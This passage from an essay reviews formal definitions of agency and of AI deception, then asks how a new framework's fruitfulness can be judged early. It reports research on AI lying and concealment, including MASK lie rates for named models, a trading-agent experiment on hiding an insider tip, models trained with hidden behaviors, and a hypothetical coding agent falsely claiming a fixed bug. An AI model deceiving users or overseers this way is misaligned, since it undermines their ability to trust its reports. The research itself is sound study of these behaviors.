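The definition has already exposed a gap in an argument about safety. In 2021 Tom Everitt and others argued that a system that recommends content would have no incentive to manipulate a user's opinions if developers rewarded it for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt co-wrote, points out that this depends on where the model comes from. If developers build it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the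 predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which the definition counts as trying to influence them. The 2021 diagram had no mechanism variables, so it could not show this dependence.

### Thermostats, reflexes and trained systems

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat an AI system that has finished learning the same way. Its policy no longer changes, so it is generally not an agent by itself, but the training process that produced it is. They consider this an insight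 because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

Someone who asks whether a thermostat is an agent usually means the object on the wall. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to call "a system with its creation process" an agent. He suggested using another word, such as "consequentialist". His objection resembles Strawson's charge of changing the subject, and a new word would partly answer that charge by leaving the ordinary concept of an agent unchanged.

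Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. The commenter doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. One of the paper's authors replied that reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so they reflect "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. This is consistent, but it makes the definition very broad, because the thickness of a bear's fur would also reflect a decision by evolution. The author hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves rather than only inheriting agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by "agent".

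Language models are a harder case than the trained systems the paper focused on. Their settings are usually fixed once training ends, but a model playing a video game can start pressing the other button when it reads that left and right have been swapped. In *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They place language models in the last and highest group, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. But whether a language model meets the formal definition of an agent depends on what counts as its decision rule. The model is not an agent by itself if the rule is the complete mapping from every possible prompt to a response, since that mapping never changes, but it is an agent if the rule is how it acts after reading about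 its situation, since that does change.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in the mouse example. One can describe the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only if the description includes them. They also wanted a measure that allows for degrees of goal-directedness, which suits Dennett's view better than a yes-or-no answer. Matt MacDermott and Everitt had both worked on *Discovering Agents*.

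Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, goes back to prediction. One first picks a variable that might be a decision and a utility function that it might serve. For each level of success, one takes the most random behavior that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. One then finds which of these models best predicts the system's actual behavior and compares it with random guessing. For a single decision with n options,

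MEG = E[ln P(a)] − ln(1/n)

where P(a) is the probability that the best model gave to the action the system took, and E is the average over the system's behavior.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts that it will do so 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be due to chance.

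MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. They also tested the measure in a small simulated world where the task was to reach a goal next to a cliff. A system that did this optimally scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, but only 17 to 21 when it was two to four squares, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When they had a program search for the utility function that best fitted the behavior, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for all goal sizes, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

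The rock is also a problem for this measure. Suppose rocks come in ten sizes and only one blocks the pipe. If a modeler treats the rock's size as a decision and blocking the water as its goal, the rock gets the maximum score, ln 10. The modeler shouldn't treat size as a decision, but the formula doesn't prevent it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behavior only in the conditions where they observe it. They suggest that changing those conditions, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

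The definitions disagree about some simple systems. The last column applies the MEG formula to cases that MacDermott and colleagues did not discuss.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | may count as an agent | not an agent | high score if its size counts as a decision |
| Working thermostat | borderline | agent only with its designers | high score for keeping the room at the set temperature |
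| Go-playing network that has stopped learning | agent | agent only with its training | high score for winning |

The disagreement about the go-playing network matters most for AI safety. Predicting what a finished system will do requires a definition that applies to the system itself, while a definition that includes training is more useful for explaining why the system behaves that way, or how it would have turned out in a different environment. An AI system that proposed a single definition for both purposes would need to explain how the two are related.

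### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's choices, which they call a reference frame. On the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a choice. When a person explores a room with a stick, an observer can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and one could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so an observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough,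 but not if the rule itself has to change.

For the source of action, they rely on *Discovering Agents*, which includes an example of how the answer depends on the variables in the model. A blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and the thermometer determines whether readings are correct. If a model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each description is reasonable, since somebody designed the thermometer for a purpose.

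But a concept can depend on a frame without being troublingly subjective. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, and physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, though no such rules exist yet for agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim for later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than saying that observers must choose one. They suggest, in the spirit of Dennett, that one might choose the frame that predicts or explains best. If that works, a falling stone will not count as an agent in any frame worth using.

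### Who uses the definitions

*Discovering Agents* has influenced later research. Abel and colleagues use it for one of their four conditions, and the 2024 measure of goal-directedness began as an attempt to improve on it. In 2023, *Agency from a causal perspective* replaced its yes-or-no classification with a list of dimensions, including how quickly and how well a system adapts, how consistently it pursues a goal, and how much influence it has. Power in Turner's sense is one possible measure of that influence. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system that responds well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof includes a method for reconstructing the model from the system's choices. Everitt and others also used causal models to define deception.

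However, much of this use is by the same people, which makes it weaker evidence of fruitfulness. Everitt is an author of most of these works, and Jonathan Richens worked on both *Discovering Agents* and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. There is some sign of wider use. The forum GreaterWrong's copy of the announcement of *Discovering Agents* lists 16 later posts and seven comments that link to it, but some may mention it only in passing. The most recent, from August 2024, is titled "But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?"

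Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo proposed a rival definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). They count a system as an agent if one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about hidden facts in its environment, and its outputs as good choices given those beliefs. Their definition ignores how the system came about, so applying it to a thermostat doesn't require considering the thermostat's designers. But the interpretation need not match the system's real environment. They point out that one can consistently interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing the world.

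The author who replied to comments on the LessWrong post thought the experiments were valuable mainly because people could run them in principle, which helps make philosophical arguments precise. This author did not claim to have a practical way to detect agents. The commenter who asked about reflexes agreed that the definition brings some clarity, but thought it mainly "serves to crystallise how hard it is to identify agents".

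Evaluating language models would be an obvious use. MacDermott and colleagues mention it as a motivation, but their experiments were small simulations run on a laptop, and none of the main papers here tested its definition on a language model. One obstacle is that any system that always gives the same response to a given prompt gets the maximum MEG score for the goal of producing exactly those responses, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal very little. Researchers would have to choose an effect of the text, such as whether a program the model writes passes its tests, and they could easily miss what the model is actually pursuing.

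*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* avoids the problem by offering a practical vocabulary for AI systems that developers call agents, whether or not they meet "the deeper criteria of agency". This vocabulary may be enough for describing products, but it cannot settle whether a system is pursuing a goal that its developers never gave it.

Some philosophical criticism concerns prediction. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) places AI systems that merely behave as if they shared human values in an "agential uncanny valley", where one can't assume that the intentional stance will keep predicting their behavior. MacDermott and colleagues' own results allow for this, because a high score in one environment guarantees nothing about another. In biology, DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, reject the claim that organisms have a kind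 of agency that neither natural selection nor physiological and developmental mechanisms can explain. The formal definitions don't make that claim, and the author's reply about reflexes traces agency to evolution. But DiFrisco and Gawne's subtitle calls biological agency "a concept without a research program", and whether it supports a research program is a fair test for any definition of agency. In AI research, the theorem about causal models and the problem with the recommender system count in the concept's favor.

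### How far the definitions agree

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) states that "agent definitions are not particularly controversial in the literature", at least at the level of concepts. This can be reconciled with Wooldridge and Jennings's complaint. People mostly agree that an agent is something distinct from its surroundings that perceives, acts and has goals, but they disagree about what it takes to have a goal, and that disagreement carries over into the formal definitions.

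AI researchers seem to be converging on two points about formal definitions of agency. Most now treat agency as a matter of degree, and they increasingly accept that how agentic a system is depends on which variables or descriptions the analysis starts with. The second point appears in work by Orseau, Kenton, MacDermott and Abel and their co-authors. But nearly all of them begin with Dennett, and several have written papers together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between Friedell and Aumann about common knowledge. They also agree only on what a definition should be like, and the field has nothing comparable to the equivalence proofs for definitions of common knowledge.

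An AI system could therefore make a useful contribution without inventing a new concept of agency. It could prove when a system that adapts, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, must also get a high MEG score, and find the simplest cases where a system does one without the other. Or it could propose a rule for choosing the variables, for people to test on the rock, the thermostat and the network that has stopped learning. A proposal to replace the existing definitions would have to meet Williamson's condition for a better model and reproduce those definitions' successes, including the discovery that a recommender system trained on past clicks may still be trying to change people's opinions.

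## Use in research: formal definitions of deception

Deception requires a false belief, so a recommender system could change people's opinions without deceiving anyone, for example by showing them accurate news. The traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakened the last condition, so that a deceiver only has to not believe the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He deceived her on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one. Both definitions require the attempt to succeed, so telling a lie that nobody believes doesn't count as deception.

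Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. In one example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say Steffi has deceived him by accident. Many others say she has only misled him, because they reserve "deceive" for intentional cases.

Misleading truths are the other disputed point. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, then by the traditional definitions she has deceived him but not lied, though some philosophers would call her answer a lie. A test for lies and a test for deception can therefore give different results for the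 same sentence.

### A definition based on causes

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt gave a mathematical definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). It applies to games with a causal structure, which are causal models in which several agents make decisions and each has its own utility. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate its conditions. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

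1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition treats belief as a matter of behavior. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. If it would do the same thing either way, its behavior doesn't reveal whether it believes φ.

The account of intention adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They start from the idea that a person intends to affect something if they would not have acted had their action made no difference to it. This fails when someone has two reasons that are each sufficient. Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if it couldn't affect Rufus, or if it couldn't affect Sibella, so on the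 simple account he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of results that would remove his reason to act if they were already settled. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

They then say that the particular outcome an agent intends is the best one it considers possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this gives the wrong answer for an app that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the app but one it cannot influence. On the 2018 definition, the app intends only the "watching" that happens during sleep, not the watching that its recommendations cause.

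Ward and colleagues avoid this by applying the test to outcomes in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and U its utility. The agent intentionally causes an outcome with π if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcome fixed as π would make it]

and if no smaller set of outcomes and circumstances would be enough. In words, if the agent were going to get the outcome anyway, it could just as well have done something else. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can influence. The 2023 definition of deception relies on the same kind of test.

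### The spy and the minefield

Ward and colleagues illustrate intention with a spy who has infiltrated an enemy navy, and the example also works for deception. A minefield lies either east or west of a submarine, with equal probability. The spy knows which, and radios the captain, who trusts her and steers away from where she says the mines are. Her utility is 1 if the submarine enters the minefield and 0 if it doesn't. The mines are in the east, and she reports that they are in the west. Let φ be "the mines are in the west".

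The spy always names the wrong side, which gives her an expected utility of 1, while honest reports would give her 0. If the captain were going to steer into the mines whatever she said, honest reports would also give her 1, and she would have no reason to prefer false ones. If this were fixed only for the case where the mines are in the east, honest reports would give her 1/2, so the smallest set that would remove her reason to report falsely covers both cases. That set includes the actual case, so she intentionally causes him to steer east.

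The captain steers east, as he would if he had seen mines in the west. He would steer west if he had seen that the west was clear. He therefore believes φ, which is false. The spy does not believe φ, because if she had seen mines in the west, she would have reported mines in the east. All three conditions hold, so she has deceived him.

The conditions give sensible results when the story changes slightly. If she is loyal and has misread her chart, she believes φ herself, so she has made a mistake and deceived nobody. If her radio fails and the captain happens to choose the minefield, she has not deceived him, because she did not cause his choice. If she truthfully says that a ship crossed the eastern side safely that morning, and he concludes that the mines are in the west, she has still deceived him, because the conditions do not require her message to be false.

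However, the three conditions do not require S to cause the false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper sees a forecast for a dry week and cuts the price of umbrellas to get rid of them. A customer who wrongly expects rain buys one because of the discount, but would not have bought it had she seen the forecast. The shopkeeper intentionally caused her decision, and she acted on a false belief, which he did not hold. By these conditions, he deceived her about the weather. A few philosophers might agree, since they count letting someone keep a false belief as deception by omission. The traditional definition excludes the case because he did nothing to make her expect rain.

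### Testing what a system intends

Researchers usually can't inspect an AI system's utility function or its picture of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore propose testing its behavior by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition for a system that always responds optimally to such guarantees and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so.

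They apply the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the right, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

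Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 by telling it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and it kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend the answer "apple".

Another result is harder to accept. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. The test gave the wrong answer under the first explanation but may have been right under the second. It is hard to write a prompt that makes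 one outcome certain without changing anything else.

### What evaluators measure

People who evaluate AI systems mostly use simpler definitions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. Their definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, because it is difficult to say whether AI systems literally have them. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) similarly defines deception by its effects, as signaling that systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favor. Leaving out intention makes deception easier to detect in experiments.

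Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure lying instead. They define it essentially as Sakama and colleagues first did, including the intention to be believed. Their test has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each example, one prompt puts the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another goal. Other prompts ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second AI system extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief. Evasive answers do not count as lies.

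Among the ten models in the main comparison, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models are now old, but the distinction between honesty and accuracy is still useful. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training (correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A test that checked only whether answers were true would not have distinguished the two.

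MASK simplifies the definition of lying by not checking each response for intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues write is "built into the fabric of the examples". They also deliberately exclude omissions, counting only explicit falsehoods. Starace and colleagues describe an AI character in a role-playing game that relied on misdirection instead of fabrication 95.8% of the time, mostly by framing true statements in a misleading way. MASK's comparison would flag almost none of this as lying, whereas the 2023 definition would count it as deception whenever the misdirection worked.

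The reverse can happen too. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, it wrote a scene in which it snapped to attention, kept a calm face and assured the President that the documents were safe.

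MASK labels this a lie because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the only real reader is whoever wrote the prompt, and that person doesn't acquire a false belief, so it is not deception by the 2023 definition or by Park and colleagues' definition. If one models the story itself, with the President as the target, the guard deceives him. The 2023 definition doesn't determine which of these games the model is playing.

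### The labeling problem

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test methods of detecting deception on examples that everyone could confidently label as deceptive or honest. They concluded, for three reasons, that researchers do not yet have such examples.

Some deceptive behavior is only a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by seeing whether it gives up when the owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

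Role-play is another difficulty, as with the secret service agent. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obviously fictional settings, and report that models often admitted afterward that they had lied. But these admissions don't rule out role-play, since a novelist would also admit that a character's words were false. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

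Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini may have come to believe this, in which case it was wrong but not lying. MASK assumes that a model under pressure still holds the belief it expresses when asked neutrally. Because of this assumption, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that present new evidence, but Gemini changed its answer without any evidence.

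Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, including looking only for statements that a model knows to be false. This is easier than detecting an intention to deceive, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and whether role-play counts. They consider none of the alternatives sufficient alone.

One response has been to build better test cases. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined seven families of models trained to have hidden behaviors, and found limited evidence that most of them held a belief behind the behavior. Its researchers then trained new versions of two Qwen models for testing lie detectors, and checked the models' beliefs. This check directly addresses the objection about reflexes, though a detector that works on specially trained models might still fail on others.

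*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) instead changes the situation a model is in to find out why it conceals something. The paper starts with a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but never in order to mislead anyone. Language models also choose their words partly at random, and Shkolnikov found that they sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned a higher probability to the true one.

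His main experiment used a story in which a trading system called Alpha acts on a secret tip and then reports to its manager, Amy. Amy already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other. Gemma 4 favored concealment 33 percentage points more when she did not know, and Qwen 3.6 favored it 13 points more. This is some evidence that the chance to mislead Amy affected their answers. But the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

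Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the goal of maximizing profit. If the models had been concealing the tip to serve that goal, it should have made them less inclined to conceal when concealment cost money, but they were still slightly more inclined to do so. He treats this comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not reliably represented the payoffs. It still suggests caution in inferring a model's intentions from a goal in its prompt.

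### Why researchers cite the rigorous definition more than they apply it

Smith and colleagues cite both the 2023 definition and Park and colleagues' definition for one informal sentence about causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome. Only the 2023 definition includes a formal account of intention. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents playing the game *Among Us*, mentions causal games but treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes, and measures its effect on who wins. Starace and colleagues adopt the 2023 conditions but look for intention in an algorithm's design, so they examine what the designers intended rather than what the system intends. In an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, Starace and other colleagues found that 39% gave no formal definition.

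By contrast, evaluators do run MASK. Smith and colleagues report that the AI company xAI includes MASK in its risk management framework and that another research group used it to evaluate deception. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses it in work on making models more honest. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that evaluators choose a definition largely for the procedure that comes with it.

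The 2023 definition is harder to apply than MASK, which needs only a set of prompts and a program to compare the answers. A researcher using the definition has to draw a causal model of the situation, choose alternative policies, settle outcomes one at a time and check that no smaller set would do. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every set is infeasible even for CoinRun. The definition also requires a target who ends up with a false belief, whereas most evaluations have no real target and are meant to catch attempts at deception. Lying is easier to test for because a statement can be a lie even if no one believes it.

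The 2023 definition is also hard to apply to chatbots because it infers belief from actions, and a chatbot only produces text. Smith and colleagues point out that when a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes.

Citations are therefore weak evidence that a definition is fruitful, whether a person or an AI system proposed it. Better evidence is that someone used the definition to measure something they would otherwise have missed, as Ren and colleagues did when they separated honesty from accuracy.

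The 2023 definition may become easier to apply as AI systems do more than talk. Suppose a coding agent tells a user that it has fixed a bug, then writes the rest of the program to avoid the faulty part. By the behavioral test, it believes the bug is still there. To find out whether it meant to mislead the user, one could rerun the task with a user who will accept the program with or without the fix, and see whether the agent still reports the bug as fixed.

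## Whether a new framework's fruitfulness can be judged early

The 2023 definition of deception may become more useful as AI systems do more than talk, so it is too soon to call it unfruitful. The concept of common knowledge took decades to get from Lewis's book into wide use. But an AI system could propose hundreds of frameworks in a week, and people would have to choose which ones to study long before anyone had used them.

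### Signs in the mathematics

Mathematicians often say that someone has found the "right" definition. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, Tappenden looks for the reasons behind such judgments. He thinks a definition is fruitful if it has significant consequences, and that a consequence can be significant because it helps explain why something is true.

His main example looks like a bad definition. For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol L(n, p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square number on division by p, and −1 if it doesn't. Mathematicians use it to state the law of quadratic reciprocity, which holds for any two different odd primes:

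L(p, q) × L(q, p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4)

For example, squares divided by 7 leave only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4, so L(3, 7) = −1. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves remainder 1, which is a square, so L(7, 3) = 1. The product is −1, which agrees with the law because the exponent is 3. The law is surprising because division by 3 has no obvious connection to division by 7.

Without the Legendre symbol, mathematicians have to state the law of quadratic reciprocity in separate cases. But the symbol's own definition has cases too, so perhaps it only hides them. Tappenden compares this to producing a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn". The search for an explanation of the law eventually removed this doubt. Nearly 200 years after Leonhard Euler worked on the problem, mathematicians arrived at a much more general law, named after Emil Artin, and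 the Legendre symbol turned out to be a special case of that law's central function.

There were good signs much earlier. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, and the nineteenth-century mathematician Dirichlet used a slightly more general version to reduce the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two. But at that stage the only evidence for the definition was conveniences like these, which don't always show that a definition is the right one.

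The familiar definition of a prime is a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. One could also define a prime as a number that, whenever it divides a product, divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers, but they differ for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There, 2 still meets the first definition but fails the second, because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), without dividing either factor. Number theorists now reserve the word "prime" for the second definition because the most significant facts about primes depend on it.

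An AI system could run this kind of test quickly by taking definitions that agree in a familiar setting, looking for wider settings where they disagree, and checking which definition's theorems still hold. Halpern and Moses did something similar when they moved to models where the standard rules for knowledge can fail, and defined common knowledge there by the fixed point. Someone still has to judge which wider settings matter, and in number theory that judgment rested on generations of work.

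### Results nobody was aiming for

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test that people can apply sooner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he evaluated series of theories that share central claims. A series is making progress if its new theories predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures.

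Awkwardly, Einstein's general theory of relativity earned no credit under this test for explaining a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the shift for more than 50 years. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if the theorist did not devise the theory to explain it.

For a definition, the equivalent would be a theorem or explanation that its author wasn't aiming for. The concept of common knowledge passes this test, because Lewis defined it to explain conventions and it later explained why generals with unreliable messengers can't guarantee a joint attack. Zahar's amendment is often hard to apply to people, because they may not remember or report what they were aiming for. It may be easier to apply to an AI system, because researchers can keep all its instructions and drafts and check which results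 it was trying to obtain. They would still have to allow for results it absorbed in training.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, saw a dilemma in this test. If scientists have to abandon a degenerating series of theories, they will lose some that would have recovered, but if they may keep working on it, the test gives them no guidance. Copernicus's theory, for example, implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift over the year, and astronomers did not detect this until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published it. Lakatos replied that he was appraising theories, not advising scientists.

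Someone with a hundred machine-made frameworks and time to study only five could reasonably start with the ones that have produced surprising results, and keep the others where people can find them later.

### How long recognition can take

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined the citation histories of more than 22 million papers to find out how common late recognition is. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in the best year. They measured how far the actual count fell below the line each year, divided that gap by the year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and added up the results. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0. One that gets no citations for 50 years and then 100 in the next year scores 2,450.

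The scores formed a continuous range, with no clear boundary between "sleeping" papers and ordinary ones. The highest score, 11,600, belonged to a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations rose sharply around 2002. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen was also near the top, so fame did not prevent a long delay in recognition. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. The specialists a framework is meant for may therefore not be the people best placed to see its value.

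Late recognition is still unlikely for any particular neglected paper. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of recognition falls steeply the longer it is neglected. A framework that nobody has cited for 20 years has probably, though not certainly, failed.

Citation counts also miss a lot of use. By Ke and colleagues' measure, citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now principal component analysis took off in 2002, but statisticians had been using the method for decades. Van Raan had found that more than half of the sleeping papers in physics, chemistry and engineering were application-oriented, so in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) he checked whether inventors cited them, a kind of use that counts of citations between papers leave out.

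Other citations have little to do with a paper's ideas. A 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test case.

### Forecasting impact

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modeled citations with three ingredients: papers with many citations attract more, every paper's novelty fades, and some papers are "fitter" than others. A paper's lifetime total is then

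30 × (e^λ − 1)

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers. A λ of 1 gives about 52 citations. They fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, and 93.5% of the papers were within the predicted range 25 years later.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and got unreasonable estimates for 14.75% of papers, with λ above 10, which would mean more than 660,000 citations each. They also found that the model predicted worse than early citations alone. The model's developers answered in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, which a standard correction prevents, and that the model beat early citations even without the correction. Guo and Suo (2014), in another *Comment on "Quantifying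 Long-term Scientific Impact"*, reported a mathematical mistake in the derivation.

Whoever is right, the model helps little in judging a new framework because it needs several years of citations. Its developers acknowledge that it can't predict delayed impact, such as the surge of interest in Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks after four decades. They also found that early citations are a poor guide to which papers will eventually be the most cited.

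Language models can instead judge the content of an idea before anyone cites it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two AI research methods and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known winners and added a tool for searching earlier papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included an idea published after the model's training data ended. Models without the fine-tuning did about as well as guessing, partly because a model got no credit if its answer changed with the order of the two ideas.

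Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and split them into groups of five to judge 45 of the pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, picked after the fact, raises the human score to 27, only two fewer than the system.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task, using results from public leaderboards. It does not establish that such forecasts help researchers choose what to work on.

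These results don't carry over easily to philosophy. Researchers can compare two methods by running both on a benchmark, but no experiment can settle whether Aumann's definition of common knowledge is more fruitful than Lewis's. Nobody has 6,000 pairs of formal frameworks with agreed winners to train a model on. Wen and colleagues' system was also trained only on outcomes. When they trained the model to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to about 48%, so a philosopher who wanted to know why it ranked one idea above another would get no reliable answer.

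### Logical induction after ten years

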